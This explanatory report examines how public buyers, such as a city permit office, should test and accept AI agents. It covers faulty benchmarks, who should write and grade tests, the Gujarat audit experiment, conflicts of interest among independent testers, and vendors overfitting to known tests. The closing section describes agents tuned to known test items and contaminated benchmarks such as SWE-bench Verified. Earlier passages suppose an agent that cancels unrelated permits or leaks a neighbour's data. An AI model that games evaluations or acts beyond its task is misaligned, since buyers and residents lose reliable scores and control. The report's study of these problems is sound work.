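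Newer benchmarks have similar faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7 percent of tasks overall, 20.6 percent of agent tasks and 38.4 percent of professional tasks. Typical faults include an instruction to "sort the records" when the grader accepts only one unspecified order, and an instruction to use a program that isn't installed. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and by 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

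The auditing agent makes mistakes too. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix, and only 58 percent of its findings closely matched one of theirs, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The 25.7 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate, but the maintainers' repairs confirm that the problem is common. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts are especially likely to leave assumptions unstated because they take the context for granted, and a clerk with 20 years in the permit office may well do the same.

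Human review catches many of these errors before they affect a score. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents deal with emotional customers, reports a manual review of all 580 of its tasks that found 101 needing correction. At that rate, about 35 of the city's 200 tasks would need correcting, and the pass mark allows only 20 failures. A person using the agent's tools also completed selected tasks that every model had failed. A clerk could attempt such tasks in the permit suite. If no agent ever passes a task, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating the task or its grader as probably faulty until someone has checked.

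Reviewing failures after a test also helps to show whether the agent or the test was at fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts failed attempts into four groups: the agent failed, the grader rejected good work, the task was broken, or there is too little evidence to tell. The city and the vendor could use the same groups. They should also review a sample of passes, because a review limited to failures can only raise the score.

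Sometimes the buyer's own rules are at fault. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 15 ambiguities in the written airline policy behind a later version of τ-bench, affecting seven of the 50 airline tasks. For example, the policy lets customers on the cheapest fare upgrade their cabin, and lets customers on other fares change flights. It does not specify whether a customer can upgrade in order to change flights. Some agents allowed this and others refused, but the answer key accepted only one answer per task.

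Removing these tasks raised the score of GPT-5, the strongest agent, from 60.0 to 64.5 percent, but raised the scores of two other models by less than one point. Deciding which readings of a policy are defensible takes judgment, and Cao studied only two policies. But the benchmark's maintainers independently revised all seven tasks. They revised the tasks one at a time and left the policy unchanged, so two tasks that depend on the same ambiguous clause now have opposite answers.

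The permit rules could easily contain such a gap. Suppose a new tenant applies for a permit at 14 Alder Street, where the household limit is two and two former tenants still hold permits. The agent might cancel an old permit, refuse the new one or refer the case to a clerk, and the right choice may be unclear from the rule. The city should amend the rule itself, because residents will face the same ambiguity after the test. In Cao's second policy, on retail orders, the ordering tools blocked every action that the ambiguous wording might have allowed, and no task was affected. The permit database could likewise block any permit that would exceed the household limit.

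### Grading what an agent does

An agent can change anything its tools can reach, so the grader has to check more than the requested permit. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking both relevant and unrelated records, and including every acceptable final state in the answer key. The Alder Street task already covers unrelated records, so an agent that also cancelled the former tenant's permit would fail.

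Some forbidden actions leave the records unchanged. For example, the agent might breach a neighbour's privacy by looking up their permit and telling the applicant about it. The grader can detect this only from the log of tool calls and messages. The city therefore needs a list of forbidden actions for the whole suite, as well as a correct final state for each task.

The test results should also include cost. Rystrøm and colleagues note that agents can differ in running cost by orders of magnitude, depending on the price of the model and how much text it processes. A fixed fee per application would leave the risk of high running costs with the vendor, but the city would still pay for its clerks' time. If a referred case takes a clerk 12 minutes, an agent that refers 10 percent of the 30,000 applications creates 600 hours of work a year, while one that refers 40 percent creates 2,400 hours.

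The two agents could get the same score if the grader accepted referral as an answer to any task. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and decide a case it should have referred. For each task, the answer key should mark referral as required, acceptable or wrong. Someone should also try to finish a few referred cases from the agent's notes, because the city saves little if the clerk has to start again.

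Ho and colleagues argue that the whole workflow should stay within set limits for accuracy, safety, referral and recovery from errors, under realistic conditions and over time. A suite of separate tasks tests only part of this and does not show, for instance, what happens when the agent refers 60 cases to staff on a morning when two clerks are ill.

### The Colorado trial

Buyers often ask the people who will use a system whether it works. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado that compared users' opinions with measured results. The researchers worked with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor on a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims. Adjudicators often have to ask a worker or employer for more information about why a job ended. The tool suggested topics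 and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit. It was not an agent, because a person chose what to send.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims. Each week they prepared questions for about ten claims. Each adjudicator alternated weekly between working with the tool and without it, starting in a randomly assigned condition. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts, without knowing who or what had written them.

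All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two sometimes, though only half thought it saved time. The tool reduced average drafting time by only four seconds, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.8), and reviewers did not clearly prefer drafts written with it (p = 0.37). It sped up some cases that were already quick, but in complex cases the time adjudicators spent editing cancelled out the time saved on the first draft.

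A comparison with old records would have been misleading. In 54 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions originally sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the original questions. But they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original questions, by 56 percent to 26 percent. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study. Without a control group, the department could have credited the tool with an improvement that people also achieved on their own.

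The trial was small, and the department did not choose the adjudicators at random, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and it seemed to improve their work. This may mean that the tool makes decisions more consistent, but two people are too few to establish that. The trial used past claims, so it did not measure whether claimants got decisions sooner.

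Other tools have done better. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that explains benefit rules to caseworkers. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40 percent in a randomised trial, but use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. A buyer therefore cannot assume that staff approval means better work, or that a gain in a trial will last in daily use.

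This limits what the city can prove with a user acceptance test. Clerks who try the permit agent can say whether its notes are clear, whether it fits the way they work and which common cases the test writers forgot. Their opinions are good grounds for fixing or rejecting an unusable system, but Ho and colleagues call user satisfaction "necessary but insufficient" for a decision to buy. If the vendor promises to halve processing time, the city should time comparable applications with and without the agent.

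### Test sets, past cases and live pilots

The city can gather evidence in four main ways, which differ in how closely they resemble real work and how much risk they create for residents.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Whether the agent follows agreed rules, including in rare or dangerous cases | Effects on staff, waiting times or residents |
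| Replay of past cases | Performance on real documents in their real proportions | How applicants would have answered different questions |
| Running beside staff without effect | Performance on current applications, at little risk to residents | How residents and clerks respond to the agent |
| Randomised pilot | Whether using the agent changes errors, waiting times or staff hours | How often very rare failures happen |

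A replay gives the agent last year's applications and compares its decisions with the clerks'. The applications include blurred scans and odd requests that nobody would think to invent. But the archive contains only answers to questions that a clerk asked. If the original clerk never asked for a moving date, the agent cannot learn it by asking. The Colorado trial, which also used past claims, had much the same limit. It stopped at drafting the questions because nobody could send them and wait for a reply.

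The clerks' decisions may also be wrong, so the city should not treat every disagreement as the agent's error. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating operational records as if they had been collected for comparison. Its example is California's reports on how often self-driving test cars hand control back to a person. Companies choose their own routes and conditions, so a lower rate does not prove that a car is safer. Similarly, a low complaint rate in another city may only mean that its permit rules are simpler or that complaining is difficult.

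When the agent runs beside staff, it receives each new application and records what it would do, but cannot issue permits, charge fees or write to residents. A clerk decides each case without seeing the agent's proposal. In four weeks the city would collect about 2,300 current applications. A second clerk could review the cases where the agent and the first clerk disagreed, and a sample of those where they agreed, since both could be wrong. A four-week trial in March would still miss applications from students who move in September.

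Only a randomised comparison can reliably show whether the agent causes an improvement. The city could randomly assign some live applications to the agent and the rest to clerks. It could also switch offices to the agent one at a time in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) highlights effects that change as people gain experience with a tool, which a short pilot could miss.

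Such a pilot would need about 6,700 applications in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5 to 4 percent, at the usual level of statistical significance. That is more than five months' work for the city's whole permit office. A pilot takes even longer when outcomes are slow to appear. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) tested whether AI could place refugees in Switzerland where they were more likely to find jobs. Officials randomised cases from January 2020 to June 2023, and the researchers then had to follow the refugees' employment. The trial could measure whether refugees actually found jobs, which a set of invented cases could not have done.

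A fixed test set is the easiest evidence to tie to payment, because both parties can agree on the answers in advance and run the test in days. The vendor could reasonably object to a payment that depends on staff hours saved, since it does not control how the city trains its clerks or fills vacancies. Live use may itself count as acceptance, so the city could use the fixed set to decide on acceptance and run the agent beside staff before it goes live. It could then use the randomised pilot to decide whether to expand from one district to the whole city.

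## Whether vendor, buyer or third party should write the tests

If acceptance depends on a fixed test set, whoever writes the set has a lot of influence over whether the vendor gets paid. Writing the tests involves at least five jobs, and different parties can do them.

| Job | What it means in the permit purchase |
|---|---|
| Choosing what matters | Deciding that the suite will measure double charges, and that one is worse than an unclear message |
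| Writing items | Drafting the Alder Street application and its correct final state |
| Running them | Resetting the records, sending 200 applications to the agent and keeping the logs |
| Grading | Deciding whether each attempt passed |
| Ruling on disputes | Deciding whether a failure counts when the vendor says the task was faulty |

A party can write tests and still have little control over the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the resources needed to run it, such as computing power and access to the model. It opens with a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

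Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Still, the city would have the same problem if its clerks wrote all 200 tasks but the vendor ran them on its own machines and reported the score.

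*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it can blur. A clerk who grades the first 20 attempts, for instance, will often find a task that needs rewriting. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a newsletter article, advises agencies to record who designed, ran and reviewed each test, and what expertise each of them had. The city could record this on a single page.

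### The case for the vendor

The argument for letting the vendor write the suite has four premises:

1. A useful test looks for faults where they are likely to be.
2. The vendor knows most about where they are, because it has watched earlier versions fail and handled other customers' complaints.
3. The vendor can spread the cost. If each task takes three hours to write and check, at $50 an hour, 200 tasks cost $30,000. A vendor with 50 city customers could bring that down to $600 each.
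4. The vendor should have to show that its product conforms. US federal purchasing rules already make contractors responsible for keeping evidence of this, which Ho and colleagues consider important because agencies are short of staff.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, though the other three are mostly right. Fifty cities could share tasks about reading an electricity bill or charging a card only once, but few will have the 60-day rule.

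The objection is that the vendor gets paid if the agent passes. A vendor that knows where its agent fails also knows which tasks to leave out. It doesn't have to lie, because it can simply measure the things its product does well. (It can also tune the agent to the tests, whoever wrote them.)

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what vendors report when they can choose. It analysed 39 completed AI FactSheets, a form for vendors published by the GovAI Coalition, which began among US state and local governments and now includes more than 600 public bodies. The form has 23 open-ended questions, including how the vendor measures performance and how well the system currently performs. Two researchers separately scored the forms for transparency on a published three-point scale, then settled their disagreements. The study also interviewed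 nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that. But 21 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Vendors that did report a score usually described the test data only as internal or proprietary, and none had used a public dataset. In one form, the vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of very little use to a buyer. In another, the vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time.

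The interviews help explain this. Vendors often treated the FactSheet as advertising because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Several worried that competitors could get their answers through public-records laws, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their product on another company's model and could not answer questions about that model. Some agency staff also wanted a sales document. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works."

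The study is limited evidence about acceptance tests because the nine vendors interviewed came from firms with no more than 200 employees, and the FactSheet is voluntary, public and open-ended. A contract could name the metric and protect confidential results, which would remove several of the vendors' reasons for disclosing little. The study is therefore stronger evidence against letting vendors choose what to measure than against letting them draft tasks.

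Vendors may write honest tests to protect their reputations. Most of the vendors interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because they thought it would set their product apart. But a reputation for honest testing helps a vendor only if customers can tell a hard test from an easy one, and few of the FactSheets would have let them.

It is unclear whether requiring vendors to complete fact sheets would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* recommends making them a condition of winning and renewing state contracts. This would produce more fact sheets, but they might not be more informative. Kuehnert and colleagues leave the effect of mandatory disclosure to future research, and warn local governments not to base rigorous technical evaluation on the FactSheet. They expect good oversight to also need independent audits,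 pilots or system tests.

The city can get most of the benefit of the vendor's knowledge without giving the vendor control over the tests. It can ask the vendor for draft tasks and a list of known failures, then let the clerks decide what to include. If the vendor leaves out a failure it knew about, the city at least has a written statement it can use against the vendor later.

### The case for the buyer

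An acceptance test has to show whether the agent can do the city's work, and the city knows that work best. Its clerks know how many applicants drive company cars and what happens to a resident who gets a permit for the wrong zone. The city also has to issue refunds, handle complaints and use staff time when the agent makes mistakes, so it has a reason to include difficult cases. It should therefore decide what matters and write the test items.

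One objection to having buyers write the tests is that they lack the skill. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists finds that state purchasing offices typically lack the capacity to assess the risks of algorithms. A permit office is unlikely to be better equipped than either.

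Dividing the work solves much of this problem. A clerk can write a realistic application and the correct decision without knowing anything about language models. Resetting a database 200 times and keeping usable logs takes technical skill, but the city can hire someone for that. The clerks will still make mistakes when they write tasks, as experienced researchers do, so someone with testing experience should review their drafts.

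The more serious objection is to the premise that the buyer bears the loss, because the "buyer" is several people with different interests. Residents pay the parking fines and clerks deal with the complaints, while the official who signs the acceptance certificate may mainly want the project to look successful or to delay the invoice. Similarly, the Post Office negotiated an error rate for Horizon, but subpostmasters bore most of the consequences.

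### How buyers game their own tests

A buyer can make a test too easy. The US customs software, for example, beat every target, but none of the targets concerned accuracy. The value of drugs seized can rise because officers work longer hours or more people smuggle drugs, even if the software has become less accurate.

A buyer can also relax a target after missing it. Ho and colleagues describe how the US Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023. Claims took 218 days on average, and the agency set its 2025 goal at 215. The old target may have been unrealistic, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether an agency changed a target for that reason or just to avoid missing it again. The agency also planned to use automation to reduce its backlog, but its performance plan included little detail on how it would measure the accuracy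 of the automated steps. Without such measurement, an agency could meet its target by deciding claims faster but less accurately.

The permit manager would face similar pressure after promising the mayor a June launch. The city can check whether the suite is too easy by running it on a program that ought to fail, such as one that approves every application for the zone in the address. If that program gets close to 180 passes, the suite needs harder tasks. The city could also have clerks attempt some of the tasks under normal working conditions, to compare the pass mark with current practice.

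A suite can be hard and still favour one supplier. If the clerks write their tasks after a month with one vendor's trial product, they may unintentionally require the agent to look up the address before reading the registration, because that product works in that order. A rival agent that reaches the same correct result in a different order would fail. The clerks might also leave out handwritten documents because the trial product could not read them. Officials who want a particular vendor to win could do the same on purpose.

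This kind of favouritism is an old problem in public purchasing. US federal rules have long barred agencies from writing requirements around one manufacturer's product unless the particular feature is essential. They also generally prevent a company that writes the specifications for a competition from supplying the product. Documented cases involving AI agents are hard to find, perhaps only because few buyers have used such tests yet.

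The risk is greatest when the city uses the same suite to choose a vendor and later to accept the delivery. Before inviting bids, the city should run the suite on agents from at least two unrelated vendors and look closely at any task that only one vendor's agent passes. Bidders should also see the grading rules and some sample tasks early enough to object.

A buyer short of money can delay payment by making the test harder. Suppose the agent is ready on 10 June, but the permit office has no money left until its new budget year starts on 1 July. An official could ask for 40 more tasks about motorcycles, and the extra work would push the invoice into July. The vendor could refuse, because one side can't normally change a condition of payment after signing. US contract law also generally prevents a party from relying on an unmet condition if its own wrongful conduct caused the failure.

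Strict grading is harder to challenge. The official could fail every message that leaves any doubt, or take three weeks to supply the test records. To discourage delay, the standard federal payment clause treats acceptance as happening seven days after delivery, but only for calculating late-payment interest, and not if the parties disagree about quality. A buyer could therefore avoid the interest by disputing quality.

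GSA's clause gives it the right to test with its own benchmarks. Vendors can tolerate such a right more easily because the clause does not tie payment to the scores. Where payment does depend on the scores, the parties should agree on the suite and the grading rules before the vendor starts work, and the person responsible for the budget should not do the grading.

### The case for a third party

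An outside tester seems to solve both problems. The vendor gains from a pass, and the buyer's officials may gain from a pass or a failure, but a tester with no stake in the result has no reason to favour either side. A specialist will also run the tests better than a permit office would, and both parties are more likely to accept the score.

This argument depends on the tester having no stake, but someone has to select and pay the tester. If the vendor does, a tester known for being strict may get less work. If the buyer does, the tester may learn to report what the buyer wants to hear. A tester also knows no more about permits than the vendor. TAIRC notes that an independent evaluator can still choose the wrong metric or an unrepresentative set of tasks.

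Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and food inspectors have the same conflict of interest. One large experiment has measured the effects of this conflict and of changing the arrangement.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

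Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
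- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

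Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. Auditors put 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19 percent. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

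The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The drop came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the improvement was at plants far above it.

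The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a higher fee without repeat readings would leave auditors free to take side payments. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

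Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now matches auditors with plants, and the plants pay a fixed cost. Plants can therefore still pay for the audit, as long as they have no say over who does it or what it costs.

### What carries over to AI agents

Of the five jobs, the experiment provides evidence mainly about running tests and grading them honestly. Gujarat's auditors used standard equipment to check listed pollutants against legal limits. They did not decide what counted as pollution, so the results provide little evidence about whether an outsider would choose the right tasks for a permit office.

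The Gujarat results do cast doubt on some current proposals. Ho and colleagues cite the experiment when they suggest that agencies could require AI vendors to hire third parties to design and carry out quality assurance plans. But plants under Gujarat's old system also hired third parties, and nearly a third of the readings were false. An Illinois law has a similar weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. If the developer can choose its auditor freely and negotiate the fee, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

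A single city can't copy the whole system, because random assignment needs several testers and many purchases. It can copy the fixed fee, which should cover the work and not depend on the score. It can also have someone else check a random 20 percent of the grades. If the tester has wrongly passed 10 of 200 attempts, a check of 40 will include at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. The checker should grade the logged attempts instead of running the tasks again, since the agent may behave differently the second time.

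### Who offers independent AI testing in 2026

The city needs someone to test how an agent handles cases such as disputed parking permits, but most of the best-known independent AI testers examine whether the most advanced models could cause serious harm, for instance by deceiving people or helping to make biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this field as much less mature than conventional security auditing and says all of its specialist organisations are in the United States and Britain. It names Apollo Research (deception), Transluce (models' internal workings) and SecureBio (biological risks).

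AI developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and found that developers had carried out 68 percent of them internally. A few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The count includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more of these financial links.

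Testers have different ways of paying for their work:

| Tester | Where its money or resources come from | Possible pressure |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models | Donations, plus model access and free usage from AI companies | A company could withdraw access |
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | Funding that includes paid work for partners, some of them AI companies | A client may own the test |
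| NIST | The US government | Political priorities and budgets can change |
| A testing contractor hired for one purchase | Usually the buyer | The contractor may want more work from the buyer |

METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. It is funded by donations, so it does not have to please paying clients, but it has relied on companies for access and usage credits. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them future access, even when nobody asks them to.

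A company that pays for a test can gain control of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI, whose own models take the test, commissioned Epoch to write 300 difficult mathematics questions for it. OpenAI owns the questions and can see both the questions and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch holds back. Epoch has since committed to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Its *support us* page also says that it charges partners at least what industry consultants would and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. These disclosures help a buyer judge the conflicts of interest but do not remove them.

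A city that hires a third party to write its test tasks should state in the contract that the city owns them. Otherwise the third party could sell the same tasks to the vendor as practice material.

Testers have begun to agree on standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, which formed in December 2025 to coordinate them, has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. Adan and colleagues add that an evaluator should have enough time and computing power, and freedom to choose methods and present the results. The city could put most of this into a tester's contract at little cost.

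Some people want the government to do more of the testing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls for publicly funded institutes with legal protection from the companies they evaluate. However, public money doesn't guarantee that a testing programme will last. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that NIST had continued a promising programme for testing AI applications in realistic settings beyond its pilot.

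NIST has since started another programme, in which developers can volunteer to have their models tested on data they have not seen (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The first phase covers three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and will accept very few others. The programme may become a useful template for a shared testing service, but it won't test a permit agent soon.

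The city is more likely to hire an ordinary software-testing firm or work with a university, as Colorado did for its trial with benefits adjudicators. For large computer projects, US governments often use independent verification and validation, in which a party independent of both the developer and the team managing the purchase checks the work. Under IEEE 1012, a long-standing engineering standard, that party's independence depends on whether it has its own technical staff, its own management and a budget the developer doesn't control. Separate management and a separate budget address much the same problem as Gujarat's central fund.

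There is little direct evidence that any AI tester is independent in practice, because policies and disclosures show only what a tester has promised. Repeat readings showed how inaccurate the Gujarat auditors' reports were, but nobody seems to have published a similar check on AI evaluators. Until someone does, a buyer should rely more on how it pays and checks the tester than on the tester's claim to be independent.

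### Who should do each job

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* uses two steps to identify who is both capable of writing an evaluation and suitable to write it. Asking who is capable and who is suitable for each job separately gives different answers for different purchases.

| Job | Small buyer, such as the city | Large agency | Low-stakes purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what matters | Permit manager and clerks, with residents' views | Programme staff, with approval from a separate evaluation team | The staff who will use it |
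| Writing items | Clerks, using the vendor's list of known failures | Programme staff and evaluation team | Vendor, plus about 20 examples from staff |
| Running them | Outside tester on a fixed fee | Tester drawn at random from an approved pool | Vendor, with staff running their own examples |
| Grading | Program and clerks, with an outside check of 20 percent | Tester, with a second tester checking 20 percent | Staff |
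| Ruling on disputes | Expert named in the contract | Contracting officer, advised by a neutral expert, with a right of appeal | Nobody; the buyer can cancel |

For the city, the most important division is that the clerks decide what a correct permit is, while the tester runs the agent and keeps the logs. Neither can produce a pass or a failure alone without leaving evidence. The clerks' grading is still a weak point because their manager may have a stake in the result, so the outside check should cover failed attempts as well as passes. Residents should have a say in what matters, since they are the ones who will be charged twice. The city could start cheaply by interviewing a few people who have complained about permits.

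Cost may rule out outside testing for a smaller purchase. If the testing cost $20,000, it would add 40 percent to a $50,000 contract but 2 percent to a $1 million contract, which is about the median value the Federation of American Scientists reports for a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts. Several cities could share a tester and the tasks that do not depend on local rules, perhaps through a cooperative purchasing agreement, in which one government negotiates a contract that others can adopt. The Federation warns that such agreements can lock many governments into the same terms. A mistake in a shared suite would likewise affect every city that used it, so each city should still write tasks for its own rules.

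If the city can't afford a tester, the vendor can run the suite while a city employee watches and receives the full logs. This arrangement is weaker, because the employee may not notice if the vendor submits a specially prepared version of the agent. The city should then give more weight to running the agent beside its staff before it goes live.

The vendor and the city should agree on the expert before the test, when neither knows which decisions it will want. The Horizon contract named one in advance but let the buyer veto the expert's decisions, which weakened the arrangement. The expert may also have a reason to favor the vendor, which may sell to dozens of cities and could offer further work, while the city may never need an expert again. A state agency or professional body could appoint the expert instead. The expert should only read the log, the task and the permit rule, and decide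 whether the agent failed, the grader made a mistake or the task was faulty.

A large agency can come much closer to the Gujarat system. It buys often enough to keep a pool of testers, assign them at random and pay them from a budget that the programme office does not control. It could drop testers whose grades repeatedly differ from the second check. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing academics and technical experts under a US law that allows temporary assignments to federal agencies, which would help an agency that can't hire a permanent team. Under a federal contract, a formal claim goes to the contracting officer, who works for the buyer. The vendor can appeal to a board or a court, but appeals take time, so a neutral expert's early opinion would still be useful.

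A low-stakes purchase does not justify most of this work. Suppose the city pays $3,000 a year for a tool that drafts agendas for internal meetings, and a person reads every draft. The vendor's own tests and an afternoon spent trying the tool on 20 old agendas would probably be enough. Staff can see most of the tool's mistakes, and the right to cancel with a refund in the first 60 days protects the city better than an expert's ruling would. If the city later lets the same tool send notices to residents without review, it should treat that as a new purchase.

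## How vendors and agents overfit to known checks

Even if the clerks write a fair suite and an outside tester runs it honestly, the vendor still controls the agent and probably knows something about the test. The vendor may have seen sample tasks, suggested some, or watched the suite run during a pilot. Overfitting to a check means raising the score on a known test without a matching improvement in the work the test is meant to measure.

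In US law, fraud generally requires that the vendor made a false statement about something important, that it knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was, and that the buyer relied on it. A vendor that quietly tunes its agent to the 200 permit tasks gives the city a misleading score, but may not have committed fraud. If it also certifies that it never saw the tasks, it probably has. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the federal government on a false basis can owe three times the government's loss, and many states have similar laws.

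An improvement is legitimate if the quality of the work rises along with the score. The vendor's motive is not enough to judge this, because a vendor that cares only about passing may still end up with an agent that handles permits better, and an honest vendor can overfit by accident.

### Training on the buyer's sample tasks

Suppose the city publishes 20 sample tasks with their answers, including the Alder Street task, and the vendor trains its agent on all of them. This isn't misconduct, because the city published the samples for vendors to learn from. It is overfitting if the agent learned only that the permit for 14 Alder Street ends on 2 May, which won't help it with other residents. If the agent instead learned that a temporary permit ends 60 days after the move, it will do better with every new resident whose registration is out of date.

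The city can separate general improvement from improvement only on the sample tasks by comparing scores. Suppose the agent passed 80 percent of all tasks before the training, and afterwards passes every sample task and 88 percent of the tasks it has not seen. Eight points of the 20-point improvement on the samples carried over to new tasks, and the other 12 did not. Even 88 percent may overstate how well the agent handles real applications. If the applicants in the clerks' tasks always attach an electricity bill, but a third of real applicants attach a lease, the agent may have improved only at reading bills.

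*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples coming from the Arena. They then compared each copy with another company's model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the comparisons, respectively, but they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

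Singh and colleagues suggest that the gains are highly specific to the Arena and may be overfitting. The evidence is mixed. The researchers treated ArenaHard as a held-out test, so the gains there show that the model had learned something that carried over to other requests of the same kind. LMArena, which runs the website, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a language model judged these answers instead of people. The multiple-choice exam is a poor test of conversation, and likewise the permit vendor should not have to prove that its agent also got better at dog licences. A fairer check would have asked new users to make their own requests and say which copy they preferred.

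The sample tasks become a problem if the city also counts them in the final score. An agent that has memorised all 20 needs to pass only 160 of the other 180. If its true success rate on those is 85 percent, its chance of passing the evaluation rises from 2.5 percent to about 8 percent.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train language models on enormous collections of public text and code, which may include tests posted online.

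The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, the agent gets a real problem report from one of 12 open-source projects and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The original fixes are public, so a developer that trains on public code may also train on the answers (contamination). OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, and the faults helped reveal the contamination.

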